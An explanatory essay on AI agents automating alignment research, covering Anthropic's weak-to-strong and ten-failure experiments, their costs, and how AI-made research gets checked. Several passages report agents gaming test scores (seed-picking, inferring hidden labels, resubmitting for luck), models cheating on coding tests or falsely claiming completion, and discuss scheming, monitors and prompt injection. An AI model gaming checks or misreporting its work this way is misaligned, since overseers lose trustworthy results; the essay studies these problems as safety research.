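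Rapid improvement in the models can hide a loss in the same way. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In a test of how much each new model can speed up training code, the speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in less than a year. At this pace, the gain from a new model can offset the time people lost learning to use the previous one.

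A company's total output can also hide a dip when its teams adopt agents at different times. For example, a company might have ten teams that each produce 10 units of research a quarter. When a team adopts agents, its output falls to 7 for one quarter and then stays at 13. If all ten teams adopt together, the company's output drops from 100 to 70 before rising to 130. If one team adopts each quarter, the company's output falls to 97 in the first quarter, returns to 100 in the second, and keeps rising until it reaches 130. The total never falls by more than 3%, even though every team loses 30% of its output for a quarter. The company could find the dip by comparing teams' output by months since each adopted agents.

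In some places, productivity may not dip at all. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team ended its sessions so it could spend the time improving its systems. Agents had freed experienced people to build better tools without taking anyone away from research.

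### What the figures leave out about safety

Nearly all of these measurements concern capabilities research or a company's research as a whole. Anthropic has published one separate figure for safety. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12% that week. Together, the two figures don't show how much of the safety work AI did.

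A single week can't show a trend and may not be typical. At OpenAI, most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Measuring only those weeks would have made the company look far more focused on safety than measuring only June. The result would also have depended on whether testing a new security control counts as safety research.

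Safety teams' share is so small that their output could dip severely without visibly affecting the company's total. If research output were divided in the same way as Anthropic's computing power, halving the safety teams' output would reduce the total by 3%, and a gain of just over 3% everywhere else would offset it. Computing power is also a poor measure of what safety teams achieve, because so much of their work depends on judgement.

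METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has since proposed that AI companies regularly measure how they allocate computing power and how well they oversee their agents, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Those measurements would show whether 6% is normal. To find out whether its safety teams became less productive for a time, Anthropic would also have to record when each team began using agents, how many hours it then spent on tools and checking, and how many of its findings held up when retested.

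## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Company records don't separate alignment research from a lab's other work. Anthropic published two experiments in 2026, in April and August, that cover alignment research alone and report how long the agents worked and part of what the work cost. In both, agents beat human researchers on scored problems within days. These results don't rule out a delayed payoff, because people had first spent an unreported amount of time making the problems scorable.

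### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model (the teacher) trains a stronger one (the student). This stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher labels a set of examples, many of them incorrectly, and the student learns from those labels. Researchers look for a training method that helps the student overcome the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues used two small public models, with the student roughly eight times the size of the teacher. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

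The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*)

*Teacher* is the weak model's accuracy on a separate set of test questions, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% has a PGR of 0.5. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, errors included, scores 0.

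Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as agents, then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and their computing and model time cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the hypothetical accuracies above, the researchers' student would answer just under 65% of the questions correctly and the agents' student just over 79%.

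Each agent had an isolated workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents in another run without these starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

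Unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test. Some trained a model with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run), kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others changed the answer to a single question and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries produced by gaming the test. Even so, after agents have checked their score hundreds of times, it overstates how good their method is.

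### The same methods on new tasks

Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct, tasks the agents had not used in their search. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and its code score was still about double that of the hand-tuned methods. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics, but on code it left the student worse than its teacher. It relied on the student's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

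A test on a production model went less well. Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original search and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. Their best attempt gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they made poor use of the model, since they tried only one simple way of getting it to choose between replies. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. Somebody would still have to do more work before the April result improved a model that people use, which could delay the payoff even after a very high score.

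### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten problems rather than one. Each problem was to reduce one kind of misbehaviour in small public models, such as deception, leaking private information or sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed and tested methods in parallel for up to 48 hours.

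A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A method that scores 80%, 80% and 10% gets 40% overall, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. Agents had to improve the model's results on every benchmark to score well, because a method that made no improvement on one got zero overall.

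Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains lasted when Chen and colleagues used the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly lasted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another judges the response.

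The fixes also seem to have made the models somewhat less useful. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but these drops passed because the samples were small and the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

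Past the middle of the leaderboard, higher-ranked methods also did little better in audits. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different positions on the leaderboard for two of the failures. On deception, where the audit runs from 1 to 10 and lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. With so few methods, this pattern could be chance. If it is real, a team that counted benchmark gains would have recorded a false boom, with scores rising steadily through the second half of the climb while the model's behaviour hardly changed.

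In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much more encouraging than the April test on Sonnet 4. But the agent was trying to raise the score on the same audit used for the comparison, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems outside those ten. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

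### People and agents on the same problems

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours per idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

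The human researchers wrote proposals, which Chen and colleagues turned into code, but they never saw a score and had no chance to revise. The agents could learn from each failure and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods each received a slightly noisy score, the highest would still look better than a typical one. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

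The most striking published comparison also uses average human proposals. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human researchers' methods averaged 20%. However, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method had only a 20% advantage over the best human proposal.

Agents were cheap to run. Chen and colleagues paid their human experts $150 an hour and estimate that an agent's use of its underlying model costs about $4 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one eight-hour human proposal could cost. The $4 excludes the processors on which the agents trained their models, which account for most of the cost when those models are larger. In one run on a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), twelve agents with eight processors each worked for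 a week. The agents' use of their underlying model would cost about $8,000 at the same rate, while the 16,128 processor-hours would cost about $48,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

In the April comparison, two researchers working eight-hour days for seven days would have put in 112 hours, worth $16,800 at the August rate. The agents cost a similar amount, $18,000, and scored roughly four times as high. But the agents also had seven times as many working hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones.

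### When the clock starts

Both experiments show a quick payoff once agents had a score to improve. Within a day or so, the agents had passed the best human idea on most of the August problems. There was no long period in which they did worse than people while researchers learned how to use them. If such a period existed, it came before the reported runs, while the researchers built the environment and tested earlier versions of the agents. Neither paper reports how long that took or what other research the teams put aside, so the experiments can't show whether productivity first dipped, as the J-curve describes.

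The speed also seems to depend on having a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model that improved steadily against a benchmark in the August study, but here they had no score to show whether they were getting closer. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws during the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers they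 were marking.

Commentary on the April experiment sometimes leaves out the work of making a problem scorable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful role had been to propose research directions. The August study suggests that agents may not need people for this. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no difference in performance. In every run, the agents still needed the tests that people had chosen and checked.

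### What people built first

The table lists the main things people put in place before the August agents started, with the best evidence for why each was needed.

| What people built | What it does | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Validated benchmarks | Measure the same failure in several independent ways | Agents given one prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of its gap, but −12% and 2% on two others |
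| Agent harness | Lets agents read the literature and one another's results | Without the shared forum, the best sycophancy score fell from 23% to 17%, in single runs |
| Isolated scoring | Keeps test questions and answers out of the agents' reach | In April, agents worked out test labels from the scores they received |
| Monitors | Read the agents' code before training and their records afterwards | They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs |
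| Documentation rules | Make agents describe each method before seeing its result | Chen and colleagues did not test these separately |

The first row shows how much the benchmarks contributed. With a single benchmark, the agents worked as hard and their score rose as convincingly, but they had learned the quirks of one test. Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark per team, and almost none of their gains carried over to the tests they hadn't seen.

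A well-chosen check can also make the results look much worse. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best method that passed the check for such refusals scored 21.6. A team that hadn't thought to build this check would have reported more than twice the progress and released a less helpful model.

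Some of the August safeguards address tricks that the April agents had used. In April, agents submitted answers, which allowed them to test one label at a time. In August, they had to submit a whole trained model, and a separate program ran the tests using files that the agents had no permission to open. The monitors excluded the 39 runs (2.4%) in which agents cheated. In two-thirds of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three on its leaderboard. The lower-risk August design thus drew on experience from the April project, although the April paper gives no cheating rate to compare with the 2.4%.

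### What the set-up cost

Neither Anthropic paper quantifies this work. Wen and colleagues mention "substantial effort" to make their test data hard to game. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that an agent couldn't guess the label from how hard a question looked. They also collected code from many different models to hide stylistic clues, but the agents still learned to group the solutions by which model had written them.

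The $18,000 covers little beyond the agents' successful run, which cost $17,600 (800 hours at $22 an hour). It doesn't include people's time, and apparently doesn't include the comparison run without starting points or the many development runs in which the team learned how to manage the agents. In those development runs, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed sequence of research steps, lists of ideas written in advance and three ways of sharing results. The fixed sequence did worse than no sequence because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had tested whether an idea made sense. The lasting benefit of these runs was a simpler harness.

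The August study describes one part of the work precisely enough to estimate its cost. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses to check the labels and confirm that the benchmark provoked the behaviour in question. Ten failures with four to six benchmarks each make 40 to 60 benchmarks, or 2,000 to 3,000 items to read. At an assumed two minutes per item and $150 an hour, the reading would have cost $10,000 to $15,000. Model use for all ten searches would have cost at most $9,600. The reading alone may therefore have cost more than running the agents, and this estimate excludes writing the harness and the monitors and inspecting the benchmarks that were rejected.

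The reported cost of a comparable project outside alignment research leaves out similar costs. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents turned a raw language model into a general assistant. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, they produced a version that slightly surpassed the one the model's developer had released. Before that, the team had run other campaigns, read the agents' records after each one and reworked the tools wherever the agents had struggled. The $12,000 covers only processors and model use for the final campaign.

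Earlier versions of Athanor made agents fill in a form for each training recipe and get approval for each experiment. Zhou and colleagues found that these rules hindered stronger agents more than they helped, and removed them. Some of what a team builds for one model may be useless or even harmful for the next. The starting points in Anthropic's experiments could be another example. They helped a great deal in April, but human research directions made no difference in August. Either the newer model or the different problems could explain that.

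Agents can't yet take over all of the set-up work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how agents create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at finding where another agent has gamed a test. The value of the rest of the set-up depends on these two tasks.

### One problem, ten or a hundred

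The missing costs matter less when more problems share them. In a hypothetical case, a team spends $150,000 (1,000 hours at $150 an hour) on a harness, isolated scoring, monitors and documentation rules that it can reuse for every later problem. Each problem also needs $15,000 of work on its own benchmarks and $10,000 to run the agents. Solving one problem without agents costs $50,000, including tests and computing.

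With *n* problems, the full cost of each is $25,000 + $150,000 / *n*.

| Problems | Running cost per problem | Full cost per problem with agents | Cost per problem without agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $175,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $26,500 | $50,000 |

For a single problem, the full cost of using agents is three and a half times that of using people, and the two cost the same at six problems. A report that gave only the running cost would make agents look five times cheaper than people in every row. Even with a thousand problems, agents would never cost less than half as much as people, because each new problem needs its own benchmarks. To lower the cost further, the team would mainly have to make the benchmark work cheaper, because a better or cheaper agent would help much less. If running the agents became free, the full cost at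 a hundred problems would fall only from $26,500 to $16,500.

The same figures imply a delay. A thousand hours is a little over six weeks of work for four people, and in that time the money could have paid people to solve three problems by hand. The team would have no results for six weeks and then a rapid series of them, but a reader of its published paper would see only that agents solved a problem in two days.

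If new models or new ways of cheating force the team to rebuild everything after every ten problems, the full cost stays at $40,000 however many problems it solves. Benchmarks also become too easy over time. Chen and colleagues accepted a test only if the untrained model scored below 90% on it, so that there was enough room for improvement, and they expect to have to choose new tests as models get better.

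Both Anthropic teams released their code, so a later group can start from a working harness. If adapting it takes 100 hours, or $15,000, that group's first problem costs a total of $40,000, which is less than doing the work by hand. The group would see almost no delay before the payoff, provided someone can write a good test for the failures it cares about.

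## Arguments and evidence about checking AI-made research

For many alignment questions, nobody can write a test that settles the answer. A person has to read the study, decide whether the experiment was sound and judge what it implies. If agents speed up everything except this checking, the checking limits how fast the research can go. If they also make checking slower, the research as a whole may slow down.

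### A 200-hour project

Suppose a project takes 40 hours to design, 100 hours to code and run, and 60 hours to check. If agents code and run it ten times faster, the project takes 110 hours instead of 200, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The table shows what happens if the checking time changes too.

| Checking | Hours of checking | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes half as long | 30 | 80 | 2.5 |
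| Unchanged | 60 | 110 | 1.8 |
| Takes twice as long | 120 | 170 | 1.2 |
| Takes two and a half times as long | 150 | 200 | 1 |
| Takes three times as long | 180 | 230 | 0.87 |

Better coding agents would help little. If coding and running took no time and checking still took 60 hours, the speed-up would be twofold. The team would gain more by keeping its current agents and halving the checking time.

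Checking could well take longer when agents do the work. A researcher who wrote the code for an experiment already knows its shortcuts, while someone reviewing an agent's code has to find them. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) says that the length of an output is a poor guide to the effort of checking it. A brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The paper also points out that better models can lead researchers into fields they know less well, where checking is slower.

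A team can appear to avoid the problem by leaving the checking to somebody else. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts clock time with the difference between two whole workflows, each followed until somebody uses the result. A team that skips the 60 hours of checking finishes in 50 hours, four times as fast as before by clock time. But whoever later finds a mistake may have to spend some of the time the team saved.

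### Why reviewers may miss errors

The table assumes that checking works if people spend enough time on it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may often be false in alignment research. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed. People can reliably judge whether a picture contains a bus, even though the rules for deciding are hard to write down. They may be much worse at judging what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Whole fields have made errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

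Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to catch. When developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce more work than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Eventually, agents' arguments may become too difficult for anyone to follow.

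Agents' results are also likely to share errors, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. Suppose researchers start by estimating a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. They run ten studies, each of which always clears an honest model and clears a scheming one 20% of the time. If all ten clear the model and their errors are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 39 million.

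Now suppose that all the studies rely on one theory, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every study will clear the model whether or not it is scheming. After *n* studies have cleared the model, the chance that it is scheming is

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8), where *q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ

Here *q* is the chance that all *n* studies would clear a scheming model. Two studies lower the estimate to 3.3%, and ten lower it to 2.4%. More studies of the same kind can't lower it further, because the remaining doubt is about the theory. Researchers would therefore know hardly more after agents produced a hundred such studies than they did after two.

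In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment research, the decisive test would be to deploy the model where it could do serious harm. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

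The argument is hard to test because nobody can count unnoticed errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures on errors that evaluators caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These figures show that agents sometimes pass off bad work as good, but not how often reviewers are fooled. The models date from earlier in 2026, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch. Shared errors may also be easier to repair, because a reviewer who finds a flaw in one study knows where to look in the others.

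### A boom in place of a dip

If reviewers miss many errors, the early count of studies will overstate output because it includes studies that are wrong. This is the opposite of the error the J-curve predicts, in which the count understates early output because it leaves out new tools.

A count of finished studies can include flawed work and leave out useful tools at the same time. Suppose a team used to finish 20 sound studies a quarter. In its first quarter with agents, it finishes 30 studies and builds tools worth another 4, but 12 of the studies contain serious errors that nobody has noticed. Its true output is 30 − 12 + 4, or 22. Counting finished studies gives a gain of 50%, while the real gain is 10%. If only 4 of the studies had been wrong, the tools would have offset them and the count would have been right by coincidence.

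The J-curve's error partly corrects itself, because useful tools eventually lead to more finished studies. But an undetected error in research stays in the count until somebody finds it, and other researchers may build on it in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about agents designing their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that tries to improve the score.

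Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for the checking a team still has to do before it can rely on a result. An untested idea creates this debt only once somebody stops treating it as provisional and uses it to support another claim or decision.

This debt can grow quickly. A team with 1,000 working hours a quarter could finish five 200-hour projects without agents. With agents and no checking, it could finish 20 a quarter, or 40 in half a year. If each project needs 60 hours of checking, checking all 40 would take the whole team 2.4 quarters. If each needs 180 hours, it would take more than seven quarters. In that case, the team would average about 4.3 projects a quarter over the whole period, fewer than the five it could finish without agents, even though its output seemed to quadruple in the first half-year.

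Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that checking everything thoroughly would bring research to a halt. They propose "decision gates", points at which a named person must either check the claims the next step depends on or explicitly accept the risk of leaving them unchecked. An alignment team might put one gate before it builds a new project on an agent's finding and a stricter one before it cites the finding as evidence that a model is safe to release. The team could still explore many ideas quickly, but it would count a result as finished only after it passed a gate.

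### Starting with work that people can check

Carlsmith also sees evaluation as a major obstacle to automating alignment research, but he is more hopeful about overcoming it. He would start with research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He expects empirical alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, where scientists have a good record of telling strong work from weak. Alignment researchers also have the advantages of being able to look inside the models they study and run experiments at computer speed, often with less computing power than capabilities researchers need.

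Agents that can do this work could then help people evaluate conceptual research. Much of that help would go into scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In another, people and AI systems break a hard question into smaller ones.

Researchers can test these methods on questions that already have answers. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results in the field with help from an AI system that has never seen those results. If they succeed, the method has helped them get reliable work out of a system they couldn't check directly. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether the method helps readers find ones they had missed.

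People can also study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. For example, they might train it on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. The results would help them predict its behaviour at difficulty 3, where they can't mark its answers. This method fails if the model deliberately misleads its testers, so Carlsmith treats detecting and preventing scheming as a separate requirement.

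Carlsmith's immediate goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, so people wouldn't yet have to judge research far beyond their own level. He also expects companies to work on how to judge work that has no simple score, because commercial uses such as product design and cancer research require it too. But he warns that the solutions could arrive too late, or only with more powerful systems that are more likely to scheme.

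On this plan, the payoff would come first in experiments, which agents would speed up. Some of those experiments would be complementary investment, because they would produce better ways of checking the rest of the research. Conceptual research would speed up later, if those methods worked.

### Where Bowkis and Carlsmith disagree

Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree partly about how much an experiment can settle. Suppose AI agents find a training method that makes a small model less deceptive on five benchmarks. Another experiment can show whether the improvement holds on a sixth. Carlsmith sees this as ordinary scientific progress, testing an interpretation by checking its further predictions. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that researchers must still infer from the benchmarks how a far more capable model would behave when the stakes were high. No safe experiment tests that directly,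 so even a project with a clear score depends on a fuzzy judgement.

They also differ on how far people can rely on generalisation. Carlsmith thinks people could learn a great deal by studying how behaviour carries over from one level of difficulty to the next. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure how well a model does on tasks that nobody can evaluate. A pattern that holds from difficulty 1 to difficulty 2 may not hold at difficulty 3. A well-tested theory of why models generalise as they do would narrow this disagreement, and both sides support research towards one.

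Carlsmith considers it an open question how far scalable oversight can go. Bowkis and colleagues identify two obstacles. When people split a hard question into smaller ones, some of these may still require difficult judgement. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, for example when studies share a theory, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them.

The disagreement matters most for the overall safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that putting one together is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this work themselves to reach expert-level automated researchers, without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Bowkis and colleagues think a mistake in the overall assessment could be catastrophic, even if every study behind it is correct.

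Anthropic's August experiment gives each side some support. The agents' fixes worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, but the highest-scoring methods did little better in audits than methods in the middle of the leaderboard. Carlsmith's optimism seems better founded for individual experiments, while Bowkis and colleagues' concern seems better founded for the conclusions people draw from many experiments together. If so, the number of completed experiments could rise well before anyone can say with more confidence whether a model is safe.

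### What scientists report about checking

Evidence from other sciences suggests that AI is already moving the bottleneck to later stages of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who reported a net time saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They spent most of the time saved on more research.

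About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu has said the study didn't examine the quality of those hypotheses, although he suspects many are worth considering. A backlog of good but untested ideas would be far less worrying than unchecked results that people already rely on.

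Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that, of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A typical user who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of that on checking would lose an hour and three-quarters but still come out well ahead. By these accounts, checking comes nowhere near cancelling the gain for most scientists.

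That conclusion warrants caution. The scientists may have overestimated their savings, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Hall adds that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Respondents could also report only their own checking time, not the time their mistakes took from colleagues or later readers.

Much of the downstream bottleneck was in physical experiments and data collection, which most alignment research doesn't need. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can propose and test ideas entirely on a computer. This supports Carlsmith's view that empirical alignment research is unusually easy to speed up. But Codreanu also expects that humans will need to check results at least into the medium term, even if models get very good, partly because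 science depends on expert judgement.

About half of the scientists in the survey also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If alignment researchers react the same way, they may choose more problems with ready-made benchmarks and fewer that require new ideas. The number of studies would then rise while the field made less progress on its hardest questions, even if every study was correct.

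How much people check AI output seems to depend on the task. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. This suggests that the work that is hardest for agents also takes more human attention. The scientists may also have checked the other outputs outside the chat, which the messages wouldn't show.

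Teams may find it harder than individuals do to keep up with AI output. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave twelve Microsoft researchers, in three teams, 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. All three teams said they had trouble absorbing what the AI produced. One team stopped using AI for experiment design, and two admitted they had pressed on even though quality suffered.

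The pilot had no comparison group working without AI, so the short deadline could explain much of this. Busy observers may also have missed some decisions. The teams' requests are more informative. None asked for a stronger model, but they wanted to share the context of their AI sessions and to work through the stages in sequence rather than in parallel. These changes are complementary investment, but a team might make them quickly. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* points out that software engineers changed their working practices in barely a year after coding agents arrived.

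### Machine-checked proofs

Computers can help a great deal with checking research in fields with exact rules, such as mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal AI model had produced on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results from the remaining 719 manuscripts in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By 8 October, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts.

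When a result has been formalised, nobody has to search the proof for errors, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve and work out why the result matters. OpenAI hadn't formalised the main result in more than half of the manuscripts, so mathematicians still had to search those proofs for errors as well. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that at this scale, AI produces mathematics faster than mathematicians can understand it.

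Alignment researchers can use proofs in fewer places. They could prove that a scoring program never reveals its test answers to the agents, or that a training method has some property under stated assumptions. They can't prove that a model is honest, because nobody knows how to define honesty precisely enough in terms of the model's billions of internal numbers. If they proved something about a simplified model instead, people would still have to judge whether the simplification was reasonable, which is another fuzzy task.

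### Tests and AI reviewers

Most empirical alignment studies instead need somebody to rerun the code, check the statistics and look for signs of cheating. Agents could do much of this if they had the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. The sample is small, but it suggests an easy improvement, because teams can save these records automatically from the start.

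AI reviewers can also flag likely errors in studies. Suppose 30 of 100 studies contain a serious error. An AI reviewer flags 24 of these, along with 7 sound studies, and people check only the 31 flagged studies. If each check takes 60 hours, the average checking time falls to 18.6 hours per study. The 200-hour project then takes about 69 hours, a speed-up of 2.9. Six of the 69 studies that people don't check, or about one in eleven, still contain a serious error.

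A second AI reviewer that also catches 80% of errors would reduce the six errors to about one, provided it makes different mistakes. If it misses the same errors as the first, all six remain. Using a model from another developer, or one trained differently, may therefore help more than running the same reviewer again. Human review can't make up for this if people also tend to overlook these errors, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

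The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged the agent's work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, newer AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts found, but the agents did little to fix them.

To measure how many errors a reviewer misses, researchers need studies with known errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would give a catch rate like the 80% in the example. The catch rate for real errors could be lower, because the hidden errors would be limited to ones that a person or an agent had thought of.

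The table shows where AI is likely to shorten checking in alignment research, and which judgements would remain with people for now.

| Kind of work | What AI can help check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code for experiments | Whether it passes tests and gives the same result when rerun | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Fixes for measurable failures | Scores on new benchmarks and signs of cheating | Whether the benchmarks represent the real failure |
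| Interpretability | Whether changing a supposed mechanism changes behaviour as predicted | Whether the explanation holds in other situations |
| Mathematical theory | Every step of a formalised proof | Whether the assumptions fit real AI systems |
| Overall safety assessment | Missing evidence, contradictions and known shared assumptions | Whether the evidence justifies releasing the model |

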